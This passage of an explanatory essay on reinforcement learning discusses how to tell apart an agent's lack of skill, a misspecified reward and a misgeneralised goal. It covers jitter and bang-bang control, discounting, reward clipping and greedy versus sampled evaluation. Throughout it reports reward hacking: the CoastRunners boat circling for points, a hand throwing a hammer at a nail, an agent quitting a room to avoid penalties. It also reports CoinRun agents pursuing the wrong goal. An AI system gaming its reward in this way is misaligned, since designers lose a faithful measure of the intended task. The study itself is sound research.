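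Existing evidence is less direct. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that DeepMind trained in successive generations in XLand, a vast collection of games in simulated 3D worlds. The forum essay mentioned these agents because some readers took their erratic movement as a reason to doubt their intelligence. The paper compares the fourth generation with the fifth in several hand-designed games.

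In hide-and-seek, the fourth-generation agent hid by moving somewhat randomly, with abrupt changes of direction. The fifth-generation agent moved purposefully away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. This fits the reply, since the stakes are high during a chase and the better agent moved less erratically. But according to the paper, the abrupt turns could also make it hard for the seeker to keep the agent in view. The older agent's movement was worse but not useless, which also gives the essay's speculative claim a little support.

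Other games in the same comparison show that the amount of movement is an unreliable guide to skill. In one, an agent scores while a ball is neither in its grasp nor touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent lifted and dropped the ball, scoring during the brief falls. The fifth often pinned the ball against a wall on the slope and scored for the rest of the episode without moving. In the seeker's role, however, the weaker fourth-generation agent stopped once it could see its opponent and failed to anticipate when the opponent was about to move out of sight, while the fifth-generation agent kept following.

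### Why full power is often the best choice

Agents that control motors can alternate more violently, between full power in one direction and full power in the other. Control that uses only the extreme values of each action is called *bang-bang control*, and in many tasks no other policy does better. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, to explain why.

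Let the motor command a lie between −1 and 1, and suppose its effect on the motion is proportional to its size. At any moment, let k be the future reward that one more unit of forward push would bring, and let c(a) be the price of the command. The best command is the one that maximises

$$k\,a - c(a).$$

If commands carry no penalty, the expression is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the range. The best command is therefore 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. If the penalty is the size of the command, |a|, the best command is 1 when k is above 1, −1 when k is below −1, and 0 otherwise. Control theorists call this pattern bang-off-bang. If the penalty is a², the expression peaks at a = k/2, so the best command changes gradually with k until it reaches the limit.

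| Value of extra forward push (k) | Best command if free | Best command if price is size | Best command if price is size squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When k rises from −0.2 to 0.2, the controller without an action penalty goes from full reverse to full forward, while the controller with a squared penalty barely changes its command. Without a penalty, the action gap between the two extremes is 2|k|, so near k = 0 even choosing the wrong extreme loses little value.

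Bang-bang control need not be jittery. Ignoring friction, the fastest way to move a cart from rest at one point to rest at another is to accelerate fully for half the distance and then brake fully, switching only once. The controller alternates rapidly when it has to hold a position that needs less than full power, because switching quickly between the extremes gives roughly the right average push.

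Seyde and colleagues tested how much agents need motor commands between full power forward and full power back. They trained four algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole, replacing the usual Gaussian policy with one that could choose only those two extremes for each motor. The restricted agents generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary agents often settled on the extremes too, although they could use the whole range.

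The restricted agents might have kept up only because extreme movements explore better, making up for a worse final policy. Seyde and colleagues tested this by training new policies to imitate a fully trained Gaussian agent, so the imitators did not have to discover the behaviour. The imitators limited to extreme movements did well in every task tested except humanoid walking.

Penalising large commands changed the result as the theory predicts. When the task was to swing a pole upright on a cart and the reward favoured small commands, an ordinary agent used full power for the swing and almost none for balancing. The extreme-only agent also raised and balanced the pole, but it used full-power commands throughout and was penalised for them. Anyone who sees an agent driving its motors back and forth at full power therefore needs to know whether the reward penalises this. If it doesn't, the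 movement may be part of an optimal policy.

The theory assumes continuous time, which is a good approximation when the agent acts very often. With longer steps, a full-power command may overshoot before the agent can reverse it, so the argument for extreme actions is weaker.

### What happens when training removes the jitter

Jitter wears out machines, so robotics researchers have a practical reason to remove it. Their experiments also provide evidence about whether jitter shows weakness. If jitter is harmless, a smoother agent should score about the same, but if it reflects a weakness, an agent trained to avoid that weakness should score higher.

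Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early method, CAPS, along with a measure of smoothness that several later papers use:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

The formula splits the sequence of commands into n frequencies. M_i is the strength of the frequency f_i, and f_s is the number of commands per second. Strong rapid oscillations give a high score, so a lower score means smoother movement. Scores from different tasks are not comparable. CAPS adds two penalties to the training objective without changing the reward. The first grows with the difference between the policy's actions in successive states, and the second with the difference between its actions in a state and in a slightly altered copy of that state.

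Mysore and colleagues' clearest evidence against jitter comes from a toy task in which the agent sees its distance from a goal on a line, and the ideal action equals that distance. There is no noise and nothing difficult to control. Agents trained with standard algorithms still learned to push hard one way or the other, and their actions oscillated as they tried to stay on target. Agents trained with CAPS came much closer to the ideal. Because we know the best policy, we can say that the jittery agents had a skill gap. The researchers suspect that agents learn to oscillate early in training and then fail to unlearn it.

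They then trained neural networks to turn a real quadrotor drone at the rates the pilot asked for. The drone drew an average of 22.87 amps with Neuroflight, the best earlier network, and 4.86 amps with networks trained using CAPS, a power saving of almost 80%. But its average tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which the researchers considered acceptable for flight. Whether the old controller's jitter was a fault depends on how much the owner values battery life and cool motors against precision. The new networks also had a simpler reward, which may account for some of the saving.

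Later work found the same thing in games, where the agent chooses from a list of buttons. In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021), a method that encourages agents to persist with an action substantially reduced oscillation in driving tasks and several Atari games, with almost no loss of performance. So those agents did not need their jitter, but it probably wasn't lowering their scores much either, since reducing it would then have raised them.

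Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, came closer to removing jitter and nothing else. They took fully trained SAC policies and trained them a little further, pulling each action towards a prediction made from the previous state. In a lunar-landing task, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell from 0.296 to 0.227 and the return fell from 280.1 to 278.8. For a simulated two-legged walker, the score fell from 0.836 to 0.715 and the return from 4467 to 4419. In a hopping task, the return rose from 3330 to 3478. All three changes in return are small compared with the spread of the results, so the jitter that the extra training removed had done little or nothing to lower these agents' returns.

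The largest recent comparison had more mixed results. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept only the penalty on differences between successive actions. Their method, CATS, raised this penalty steadily from zero during training, so the agent could find rewarding behaviour before the penalty pushed it to move smoothly. They applied CATS to PPO and SAC in five simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. The smoothness score fell by 63.2% on average. They tested the policies without sampling, so the jitter they measured came from what the policies had learned.

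The results for SAC in Ant, a four-legged walking task, show how easy it is to read too much into a higher score. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training method (SAC in Ant) | Return | Smoothness score (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 3656 ± 675 | 2.286 |
| CATS, penalty rising from zero | 4251 ± 471 | 0.557 |
| Same penalty, constant at half its final strength | 3129 ± 556 | 0.532 |
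| Same penalty, constant at its final strength | 2572 ± 479 | 0.290 |
| LipsNet++, a rival method | 4283 ± 486 | 2.264 |

CATS agents moved far more smoothly than ordinary SAC agents and got at least about the same return, so the jitter was unnecessary. The gain of 595 points is less certain, because a rough confidence interval for the difference runs from about −230 to 1,420. Ahn and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty partly by its effect on return, so it is less surprising that CATS preserved the return.

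Even if the gain is real, the table gives good reason to doubt that jitter caused the earlier loss. Agents with a constant half-strength penalty were as smooth as the CATS agents but scored about 1,100 points less. LipsNet++, which limits how sharply a policy responds to its input, matched the CATS agents' return while barely changing the jitter. Mysore and colleagues found something similar in an older version of Ant, where CAPS raised SAC's average return by 25% but lowered its smoothness score (lower is smoother) by only 6%. A smoothness penalty changes the whole course of training, including which situations the agent meets and learns from. Ant's standard reward also subtracts points for large motor commands, so gentler commands can raise the return without any improvement in walking.

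The evidence of a weakness is much stronger for PPO in the same task. CATS raised the return from 1411 ± 506 to 2973 ± 140, and both constant penalties did about as well. Ordinary PPO agents therefore scored roughly 1,560 points or more below what PPO could reach. Penalizing their jitter closed some of that gap, but we still can't tell whether the jitter itself lost the points or whether poor training caused both the jitter and the low score.

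A drop in score after filtering a trained agent's commands would not show whether its jitter was useful. The filter removes the shaking without changing the policy, but it also delays the response, and the network learned to act on a system that responds at once. When Mysore and colleagues tried filtering on their toy task, some filters made the agent overshoot, and one led to a complete loss of control.

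Several of these researchers trace jitter to the fault the essay's critic suspected. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, explain that errors in the value estimates push a policy towards extreme outputs, and that a policy which overreacts to small changes in its input will shake on a real robot, where the sensors are never exact. Their smoothing method made a four-legged robot's walk steadier and more energy-efficient, and helped the robot cope with sudden changes in its target speed.

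Ahn and colleagues measured how much this sensitivity hurts performance by adding noise to what the agents observed. In the hopping task, the heaviest noise reduced ordinary SAC's return by 58%, from 2656 to 1114, and the CATS agents' return by 39%, from 3046 to 1846. Jitter that did little harm with perfect sensors was still a sign that performance would suffer with imperfect ones.

The same researchers also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to bring its hand near a target and keep it there for one second. In simulation, ordinary PPO stayed within 10 centimetres of the target every time. On the real arm its oscillations grew, and it succeeded with only 3 of 36 targets, while the CATS policy succeeded with 26. When the arm had to put down a cube, which doesn't require it to hold still afterwards, PPO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and CATS in 5. These figures come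 from one policy per method, so they are weak evidence of how reliably each method works, but they show that jitter that does no harm in simulation can make a policy fail on a real robot.

These smoothness scores each cover an entire sequence of commands, so they don't show whether the jitter came at idle or critical moments. The prediction about rising stakes therefore remains untested.

### Erratic movement and a chasm

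Some of the XLand agents' erratic movement turned out to be a way of searching, so it looked bad without revealing a limit. In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that never arose in training. It circled a block, then began throwing objects around. After some seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

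In another task, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that two pairs were close together and the third pair was not. It moved them around for most of a minute until they formed a line that met the conditions, then left them alone. The agent receives no reward signal during play, so it had to recognise the solution from what it saw.

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) says that such behaviour often looks accidental but occurs consistently. Random throwing is a crude strategy, and a person would probably have planned the ramp, but it sometimes worked, and the agent with the cubes stopped once it had succeeded. One would expect the same pattern from the essay's person with the battery, though throwing objects until something works is slower than twitching several times a second.

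In the chasm tasks, by contrast, the agents never earned a reward. The object they had to reach lay on the far side of a chasm, and anything that fell in could not get out. The solution was to build a ramp across, but the agents walked into the chasm instead. No training world had contained an inescapable place, and the paper suggests that the agents behaved as if they could not get trapped.

The fall is much better evidence of a limit than a jerky walk is. It greatly and permanently reduced the reward the agents were trained on, so the failure can't be explained by a lack of incentive. A better policy would have scored higher in the same test. Something in the training probably caused the failure, and the agents would probably also fail in other situations where a mistake is irreversible.

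A score of zero does not by itself show that an agent is weak. The agents also scored zero in a few percent of the automatically generated test tasks, but these turned out to be impossible. Some required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object, and in one a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. No policy could have scored on these tasks, so the skill gap was zero.

A real failure is not always a lasting limit, either. In a further task, the agent had to bring another player to a particular floor. The other player followed the agent around, so leading it there would have been enough, but the agent never did. After 30 minutes of extra training on that task, the same network learned to coax the other player to the right floor and earned reward consistently.

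## Reward design: what the agent was and was not paid to do

The agents that walked into the chasm scored badly on the reward they were trained on. Other agents score well on their training reward but still appear to fail because the observer has a different task in mind.

In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, although most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

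OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent would look hopeless to someone who saw only the video, even though its score was better than a human's. The score better shows how well the agent had learned what its training rewarded.

### Why circling can beat finishing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and earns 3 points, and that the full course has 60 targets worth 1 point each. In a five-minute game, a boat that circles earns 90 points and a boat that finishes earns 60, so a finishing bonus would have to exceed 30 points to make finishing better. In a ten-minute game, the laps earn 180 points, so the bonus would have to exceed 120.

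Points for targets along a route work as *reward shaping*, extra reward for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to show that shaping can change the best policy unless it is *potential-based*. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

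$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), a boat that circles gains potential on one part of the lap and loses the same amount on the rest, so its net reward for each full lap is zero.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

The penalties for the boat's fires and collisions, if any, were too small to outweigh the reward for hitting targets. Jitter often has the same cause, since many reward functions don't penalize movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a robot arm that had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for the lifting stage depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. In some runs the arm learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block.

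Researchers got a similarly unexpected result in *Skiing*, an Atari game in which the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that adding a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags produced an agent that stopped between them. The researchers then added a reward for speed.

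In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that such neglect is unavoidable when an evaluation covers only some of the qualities the designer wants. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among these qualities, with diminishing returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent's choices depend on the evaluation rather than on the designer's real aims.

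Suppose two qualities matter equally, but the evaluation measures only one, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality counts half as much as the measured one in the agent's choices, so it gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%, and the total value to the designer falls by about 5%. At λ = 0.9, it gets 1% of the effort, and the loss is about 23%. The paper is a theoretical argument without experiments, and it assumes that the qualities compete for the same effort. It explains why an agent can be excellent at whatever the reward measures and careless about everything else.

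### When ending the episode is the best choice

Irpan also passes on a colleague's account of an agent that had to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Inside the room, negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as fast as it could, which stopped the negative rewards from adding up.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, the exit is 2 steps away and the goal is 20 steps away. If reaching the goal earns 10 points, walking there returns −10 and leaving returns −2. Leaving is the best policy, so a more skilful agent would also leave. The designer could correct this by deducting more than 8 points for leaving.

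If the goal is worth 50 points, walking to it returns 30, and an agent that still leaves has a skill gap of 32 points. It probably never found the goal during training. On video, it would look identical to an agent that leaves because the reward favours leaving, so we have to calculate the return of the behaviour we expected before we blame the reward. In the colleague's case, "hard to reach" fits both explanations.

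### Rewards too far away to matter

A discount factor below 1 can also make a competent agent look short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 points that is 300 steps away counts for 0.49 points now, so an agent that must choose between that and 1 point immediately takes the 1 point. The test score is usually an undiscounted total, so this choice lowers it by 9 points. The effect grows with delay, and a reward of 1 point a thousand steps away counts for only 0.00004 now.

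Discounting can even make an agent put off finishing. In *Skiing*, the player loses reward for every moment that passes, and each missed gate adds a penalty of 5 seconds, which the game charges only at the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) points out that with a low discount factor, the agent does better by taking longer, because this postpones the penalty. If each step costs c and the penalty at the end is P, finishing after n steps gives a discounted return of

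$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n P \;=\; -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - P\right).$$

The number of steps appears only in γⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. When P is larger than c/(1 − γ), the bracket is negative, so a later finish is always better. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second loses a fifteenth of a second per step, so at γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 6.7 seconds. Two missed gates exceed that, and the agent then does best by finishing as late as the game allows. At γ = 0.998, which the paper gives as roughly the minimum for effective learning, the threshold rises to 33 seconds, which takes seven missed gates to exceed.

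The evidence on whether designers should stop discounting is mixed. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) trained PPO with discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 on three tasks that last up to about 2,000 steps. Lower discount factors gave better final results on all three, even though the evaluation used undiscounted returns. Discounting makes training more stable, which can matter more than having exactly the right objective.

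In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in language-model agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks by operating several apps, and automatic checks decide whether it succeeded. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Discount factor 0.95 | No discounting |
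|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |

With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, the first turn of a successful 10-turn attempt gets 63% of the credit for the success (0.95⁹), while the first turn of a successful 20-turn attempt gets 38%. Training therefore favours short attempts, which Ma and colleagues call a "length tax". Attempts by the discounted 4- and 9-billion-parameter models were 9% and 20% shorter than those by models trained with a standard method. The discounted models did worse mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

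The 3-point difference for the smallest model could be chance. The larger differences are more convincing, because a second training method also did much worse with discounting at 35 billion parameters (57.0% against 74.4%). Someone who saw only the discounted results might conclude that bigger models are no better at these tasks, when the training objective had limited their performance.

### Clipping, which makes large and small rewards equal

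DQN's designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning settings would work across games with very different scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet far less, but after clipping each counts as 1, so two pellets are worth more than a ghost. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) found that an agent with clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets. When they replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets during training, the new agent hunted ghosts and scored higher.

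In Time Pilot, a shooting game, removing the clipping had the opposite effect. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so neither considered rewards more than about a dozen seconds ahead. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games.

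Clipping persisted because it makes learning much easier. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* reports the median score, as a percentage of human performance, of a single agent trained on all 57 games. In those 2018 experiments, the standard algorithm, IMPALA, barely reached 60% with clipping and fell to nearly 0% without it. A version with Pop-Art scored 110% with clipping and 101% without it. So restoring the true reward without changing the algorithm can turn an agent that optimizes a slightly wrong objective into one that learns almost nothing. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the usual remedy in Atari later became a function that compresses large values without making them equal.

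Poor performance in *Skiing* can come from a distorted reward, a weak learning method, or both. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) lists the game among those that clipping makes impossible to solve, since limiting the penalty to −1 makes missing one gate count the same as missing twenty. The game is also hard because the penalty arrives as a single sum at the end, and the agent has to work out from it which gates it missed. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes an agent that estimated how much each moment contributed to the final penalty and learned from those estimates. It solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps. The best run of Agent57, an earlier system, needed 43.5 billion to reach human performance, and IMPALA failed to learn the game at all.

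### How the accident penalty decides the right amount of caution

Under action noise, the size of a penalty matters even when the agent incurs it only by accident. In the earlier choice between a ledge and a detour, with a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, the detour is best only if the penalty for a fall is more than about 23 points. With a smaller penalty, the agent should take the ledge even though it will sometimes fall.

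Usually an agent can choose among many degrees of caution. Suppose it walks beside a drop, and every square it keeps between itself and the edge costs 2 points in extra steps but cuts the chance of a fall during the walk to a tenth. If the chance is currently f and a fall costs D points, one more square of distance is worthwhile when

$$0.9 \, f D > 2.$$

| Penalty for a fall (D) | Best distance if 20% of walks along the edge end in a fall | Best distance if 2% do |
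|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 squares | 0 squares |
| 100 | 1 square | 0 squares |
| 1,000 | 2 squares | 1 square |

Only the product of the penalty and the chance of a fall matters. Staying one square from the edge may be optimal under a moderate penalty with a lot of noise or a heavy penalty with little noise. An observer who doesn't know the penalty can't tell whether the agent is too timid or too reckless, however well they know the noise.

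Clipping makes this worse. If the designer sets the penalty at 1,000 and the software clips it to 1 while leaving the step cost unchanged, the best distance from the edge is 0 squares at either noise level, so the agent walks along the edge and falls on up to a fifth of its walks. It has learned the best policy for the reward it received, but a designer who reads only the original reward rules will mistake the falls for a failure to learn.

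### When the reward was right and the agent learned another goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward was correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it learns to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, and keeps pursuing it skilfully in a test where the two no longer occur together.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

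Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin often lies on the way, so a crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, did nearly as well without seeking it, at 55.50%. Luck can't explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points over so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. They also saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

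Langosco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its path. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably.

The agent's behaviour in ordinary levels could be explained by a goal of running to the right or a goal of reaching the wall. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports the first explanation. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall. So an agent's value estimates are not a reliable guide to its goal, even when they come from the same training run.

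### A test that separates the three failures

To tell these failures apart, we can score the same behaviour by both the training reward and the intended outcome. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent with a misspecified reward does well on the training reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal does badly on it in the new setting. An agent that lacks the skill also does badly, so the next step is to move or change the cue the agent might be following.

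| Failure | Training reward in the test | Intended outcome | When the cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Low | Poor | The agent gets stuck or acts without visible purpose |
| Misspecified reward | High | Poor | The agent follows whatever earns the reward |
| Misgeneralised goal | Low | Poor | The agent skilfully follows something other than the reward |

The CoastRunners boat scored high without finishing the race, so its reward was at fault. Irpan describes the opposite case, in which a simulated two-legged runner was rewarded for forward speed and learned to slide along on its back. Running upright would have earned more of the same reward, so this was a skill gap. Irpan guesses that the agent found a trick early on that worked a little and never explored far enough to replace it. In his experience, such failures are much more common than clever exploitation of a bad reward.

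"High" and "low" reward must refer to the reward used in training. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that many agents learn from a clipped and discounted version of the score that researchers later use to judge them. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that neglects ghosts looks unskilled by the game's score, but it may do very well by the clipped score.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced two of the failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and in training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept collecting negative rewards, even though it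 could observe them.

Random or idle behaviour in that task usually earns 0 or 1, so the agent that still navigated well scored worse than one that did nothing. A score far below what random behaviour earns is therefore a reason to suspect a wrong goal or a wrong reward rather than a lack of skill.

Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues add that it must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn the task with a little extra training. Under their stricter definition, a further check is to retrain the agent briefly with the cue in its new place. Quick success suggests that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal, while slow learning from near zero suggests that it lacked the skill.

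### What repairs can cost

Changing a reward to fix one unwanted behavior often produces another. Irpan heard of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail and was rewarded for how far the nail went in. It punched the nail with its limbs instead. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

Rewarding only the finished task removes such shortcuts, but the agent may then never receive a reward to learn from. As a compromise for tasks with automatic checks, Ma and colleagues reran the checks after every turn and rewarded the change in the fraction passed. An agent that undoes a step and repeats it gains nothing, as with potential-based shaping, and the weights ensure that every successful attempt scores higher than every failed one. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 66.3% to 71.5%.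 Adding the final progress to each attempt's score, without crediting individual turns, gave only 65.4%.

Movement penalties, the obvious fix for jitter, can prevent an agent from learning the task at all. Suppose that an agent moving at random loses 5 points an episode to the penalty and reaches a reward of 100 once in 50 episodes. It averages −3 by exploring and would get 0 by standing still, so training favours standing still, even though a skilled agent could score 95.

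Seyde and colleagues saw this in simulated balancing and walking tasks with rare rewards. Their ordinary Gaussian agents learned these tasks without a movement penalty, but when one was added, they stopped exploring and ended with a return of zero. Agents restricted to bang-bang control still solved the tasks, because they could not reduce their movements to lower the penalty. An agent that stands still in such a test has a skill gap, since a better policy exists under the same reward, but the designer's penalty caused that gap.

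Even when the agent learns, the penalty can lower its score on the original task, as it did for a four-legged runner in the same study. The runner's gentler gait coped only slightly better with disturbances. Ahn and colleagues mention earlier reports that penalties on changes of action, which are meant to reduce oscillation, can increase it when rewards are rare.

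## Which policy the test measures: sampled or greedy actions

An agent with a well-designed reward can still look incompetent because of how the evaluator picks its actions. PPO and similar algorithms adjust the network's weights θ to raise

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr],$$

which is the expected return under the sampled rule. If the evaluator then takes the most probable action every time, the test measures a different policy, one that never acted during training. It may score higher or lower than the policy that did.

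The choice between sampled and greedy actions matters less for some algorithms. DQN learns action values, so the greedy policy is the one it was trying to improve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, makes a similar point about deterministic policies such as TD3's, which usually explore through external noise, so removing that noise during evaluation leaves the learned policy unchanged.

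The two rules also agree when one action has nearly all the probability. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) reports similar completion times under both rules for an agent that schedules jobs on machines, and attributes the similarity partly to such dominant actions.

### How a 51% preference becomes a trap

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with two squares, A and B, and the exit is to the right of B. In A, the agent always moves right. In B, it moves left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49.

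Under the greedy rule, the agent always moves left in B, returns to A, moves right and never gets out. Under the sampled rule, it leaves on 49% of its visits to B, so it needs about 4.1 moves on average to get out (2/0.49). The chance that it is still inside after 20 moves is 0.51 to the power 10, or 0.12%. If each move subtracts 1 point and the test stops after 1,000 moves, the sampled policy scores about −4.1 and the greedy policy −1,000, although the weights are the same.

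A tiny change would reverse the result. If the agent moved right in B with probability 0.51, the greedy policy would leave in 2 moves, the fewest possible, and the sampled policy would take 3.9. For the sampled policy, this change is worth only 0.16 points, so training has little reason to make it. (Sticky actions would also free the greedy agent, because the environment would sometimes repeat the rightward move that brought it into B.)

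Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, recorded loops of this kind in planning problems. Their network estimates how far each state is from the goal, and the agent always moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, this agent solved none of 28 problems. When the researchers stopped it from returning to states it had already visited, it solved 17. Across all eight problem types, this change raised the number solved from 209 to 243 out of 269.

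The loops in Logistics also came from a real weakness in the network, which could not represent which city a package was in while the package was inside a vehicle. Even the successful plans were nearly ten times as long as the best ones. Ståhlberg and colleagues point out that choosing actions randomly also helps an agent avoid cycles, but they preferred a deterministic test because randomness makes the results less clear.

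### When chance belongs to the best policy

An ideal agent in the corridor would always move right, but the best policy can be partly random when different situations look identical to the agent. Suppose two rooms look the same, but the door is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent without memory that always tries the left wall never leaves the second room, while one that picks a side at random each time gets out of either room in two tries on average.

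Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that the same problem arises in unfamiliar situations even when the agent can see everything relevant. In their example, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the answer, but an agent trained on a limited number of pictures can't always recognise a new one. DQN either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended.

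Let p(y) be the probability, given what the agent has learned, that the answer is y, and let q(y) be the probability that the agent guesses y on each try. The expected number of guesses is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is smallest when q(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the test allows 100 guesses.

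| Way of guessing | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the likelier answer | 10 |
| At random, 90% and 10% | 1.0 |
| At random, 75% and 25% (the square-root rule) | 0.6 |
| The likelier answer first, then the other | 0.1 |

The last strategy beats every random one, but it needs memory. An agent without memory does best by acting more randomly than its confidence suggests. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that standard ways of making a policy more random can do arbitrarily badly, because they don't match the randomness to what the agent is unsure of. For instance, a maze-solving agent should act deterministically in mazes like those it knows and explore at random in others.

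### Eight games under both rules

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two rules. ProcGen is a collection of simple video games, including CoinRun, whose levels are generated by a program. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight games for 8 million steps. Training two network designs three times each per game gave 48 final checkpoints, or saved sets of weights.

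Keshari tested every checkpoint on 100 new levels under both rules, with 384 episodes for each. Keshari also measured the random floor on the same selection of levels in the same harness (the software that runs and scores the test). Measuring the floor takes only minutes. The table gives average returns on the new levels.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
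| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
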